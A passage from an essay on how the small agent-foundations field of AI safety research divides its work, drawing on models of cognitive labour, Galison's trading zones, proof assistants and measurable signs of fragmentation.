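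Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon used a different model in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Each point on a map represents an approach to a topic, and its height represents the importance of what scientists would learn from it. "Followers" move towards approaches that others have already found rewarding, and "mavericks" avoid approaches that others have tried. Mavericks did much better than followers, and a few of them also helped a population of followers.

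Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson disputed these conclusions in 2015, tracing them partly to errors in how Weisberg and Muldoon had set up the followers. They showed that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They also found reason to doubt that scientists gain much by learning from one another when the landscape is very rugged, with many separate peaks.

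### Do the models fit agent foundations?

These models suit a small field better than one might expect. Zollman simulated groups of about ten, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that limited communication helps most in small groups.

The assumption that scientists can see how well they are doing fits agent foundations much worse. Zollman's scientists count successes, and Weisberg and Muldoon's can see how high they are on the landscape. Kitcher's need to know how likely each program is to succeed. In agent foundations, what matters is whether a theory helps people build a safe AI system, and nobody can observe this yet. Researchers can observe how many theorems a program proves or how much attention it gets, but these measures favour formalisms in which theorems are easy to prove. If researchers share a misleading measure, better communication may just lead them all to the same wrong conclusion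 sooner.

The models also let scientists take as many rounds as they need. Limited communication works by delaying agreement, so it is less useful to a field that may have only a few years to do its work.

Zollman (2010) argues that a group can keep exploring if its members either communicate little or begin with very strong opinions. If both conditions hold, the group may never agree, because nobody hears enough evidence to change their mind. Kosoy and Wentworth have each pursued their own theory for years despite criticism, so agent foundations probably has enough strong opinions to keep several approaches alive. Barriers between formalisms would then add little useful variety and make it harder to drop an approach that has failed. This is a reason to improve communication between the programs, but not to merge them.

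### Trading zones

*Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison's study of twentieth-century physics, describes how groups can cooperate without merging. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers often disagreed about what their common objects were, but they could agree on how to exchange results. Galison called the places where they made these exchanges *trading zones*, and compared their shared vocabulary to a pidgin, the simplified language that traders with no common language develop.

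One of Galison's examples is the wartime radar laboratory at MIT. The physicist Julian Schwinger could calculate how microwaves behave inside a metal pipe from the equations of electromagnetism, but the engineers needed results they could use to design equipment. Schwinger learned to express his calculations as simple equivalent circuits, whose component values the engineers could use without following the field theory behind them.

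Researchers in agent foundations could trade results in a similar way. Those who study natural latents could supply a limit on how often an AI system mistranslates a person's concept, and infra-Bayesians could subtract that limit from the reward they guarantee. The infra-Bayesians would not need to know how the others derived the limit, but both groups would have to agree on which probability distributions it covers.

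Wyeth's examples suggest where such a trade might be useful. He considers two problems especially important for safety: how people could read what a system knows, and how a system could reliably let people correct it. He relates both to what Abram Demski calls understanding trust, since people must trust what the system tells them and the system must trust their corrections. A theory of concepts addresses the first problem and a theory of decisions addresses the second, so a complete safety argument would probably need both.

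A proof assistant such as Lean can serve as another trading zone. Two teams can write their theorems in Lean without agreeing on what an agent is, and either team can use the other's theorems if it understands the statements. The teams would share Lean's logic and its library of basic mathematics but keep their own definitions of beliefs, variables and goals.

Developing a shared vocabulary takes work, which is worthwhile only if the research programs need each other's results. The comparison between condensation and natural latents was worth making because both theories try to explain shared concepts.

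### How to tell whether progress is blocked

People who complain about fragmentation seldom say what evidence would show that it does harm. Four signs would be measurable:

| Sign | How to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers prove the same theorem twice | Take a sample of theorems, search the other programs for equivalents, and count those whose later authors didn't know of the earlier proof | Some overlap: the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's, and economists described an equivalent of the infra-Bayesian update in 1993 |
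| Nobody can reuse a result | Count the proofs that depend on a theorem from another program, and ask researchers which results they needed but couldn't use | A few translations, but apparently no documented case of a team that the mathematical language stopped |
| Errors go unfound | Record how long errors survive, and estimate how many remain | The error of 2025 lasted about two months, but it was in ordinary calculus |
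| Newcomers learn only one formalism | Follow new researchers for several years and record which formalisms they can use | No figures, but Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) reports that mentorship concentrates on a few existing directions |

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen that also works for errors in proofs. Two people check the same proofs separately. If the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, then the second person found half of the errors that the first did. The second person therefore probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 20. The two people have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both people tend to notice the same easy mistakes.

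These figures mean little without comparable figures from similarly small groups that work on related topics in one formalism, because mathematicians often prove theorems twice even when they share a language. A second proof can also be a useful check. To test whether errors are harder to find in an unfamiliar formalism, researchers could give reviewers proofs of similar difficulty in their usual formalism and in an unfamiliar one, with a known number of mistakes in each. If reviewers found far fewer mistakes in the unfamiliar formalism, the language itself would be an obstacle.

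The field is also so small that a survey would give only imprecise estimates. If six out of ten newcomers know only one formalism, the true rate among similar newcomers could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Detailed interviews with people who tried to use another program's work, or who gave up learning it, might be more informative than a survey.

Interviews could also explain the shortage of researchers. According to a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Kosoy's agenda has more open problems ready to work on than researchers, so the number of competent researchers still limits progress. There may be too few jobs, or capable people may give up because the mathematics is unfamiliar. More funding would solve the first problem, while better teaching or a simpler formalism would help with the second.

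### Cheap translation and short deadlines

AI systems that can translate and prove theorems would weaken the case for a single language. If a language model can restate an infra-Bayesian theorem and its proof in terms a causal theorist knows, and a proof assistant can check the new proof, the causal theorist may not have to learn infra-Bayesianism to use the theorem. AI could also make it easy to search for duplicate theorems or to try an old argument in a new formalism.

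This would help most with differences of notation, but it wouldn't resolve contradictory assumptions. People would still have to check that the translated definitions mean what they should, and the work grows with the number of pairs of formalisms. Five formalisms make ten pairs, and ten make 45. If everything were translated through one of the formalisms, five would need only four links and ten only nine, but anything the central formalism can't express would be lost.

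Easier proofs could also make it harder to choose between formalisms. At present, a research program that produces very few theorems may lose support. If AI systems can produce hundreds of theorems in any formalism, researchers will no longer be able to judge which formalism is useful by counting theorems.

If powerful AI may arrive soon, the time needed to learn a common language also matters. Suppose learning it takes each researcher three months and then makes them 10% more productive. They would need another two and a half years to make up the lost time. Translating between two theories takes less of the field's time, because a couple of people can do it while everyone else continues their research.

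Short deadlines are also a problem for a field that uses many languages. After Dalton proposed his atomic theory, chemists took about half a century to agree on a formula for water. A field that expects to have five years can't count on competing formalisms to merge by themselves.

Wyeth would concentrate on the problem at hand. He regards AI safety as an engineering problem with scientific parts, more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity, and thinks it may be enough to understand one specific agent. One of his critics replies that the field is closer to having the basic rocket equation than to building a spacecraft, so most of the scientific work is still to come. If Wyeth is right, researchers should use the formalism that best describes the systems companies are building and translate only the results that a safety argument needs. If the critic is right, concentrating on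 one formalism now would risk relying on wrong definitions, but there might not be time to wait for better ones.
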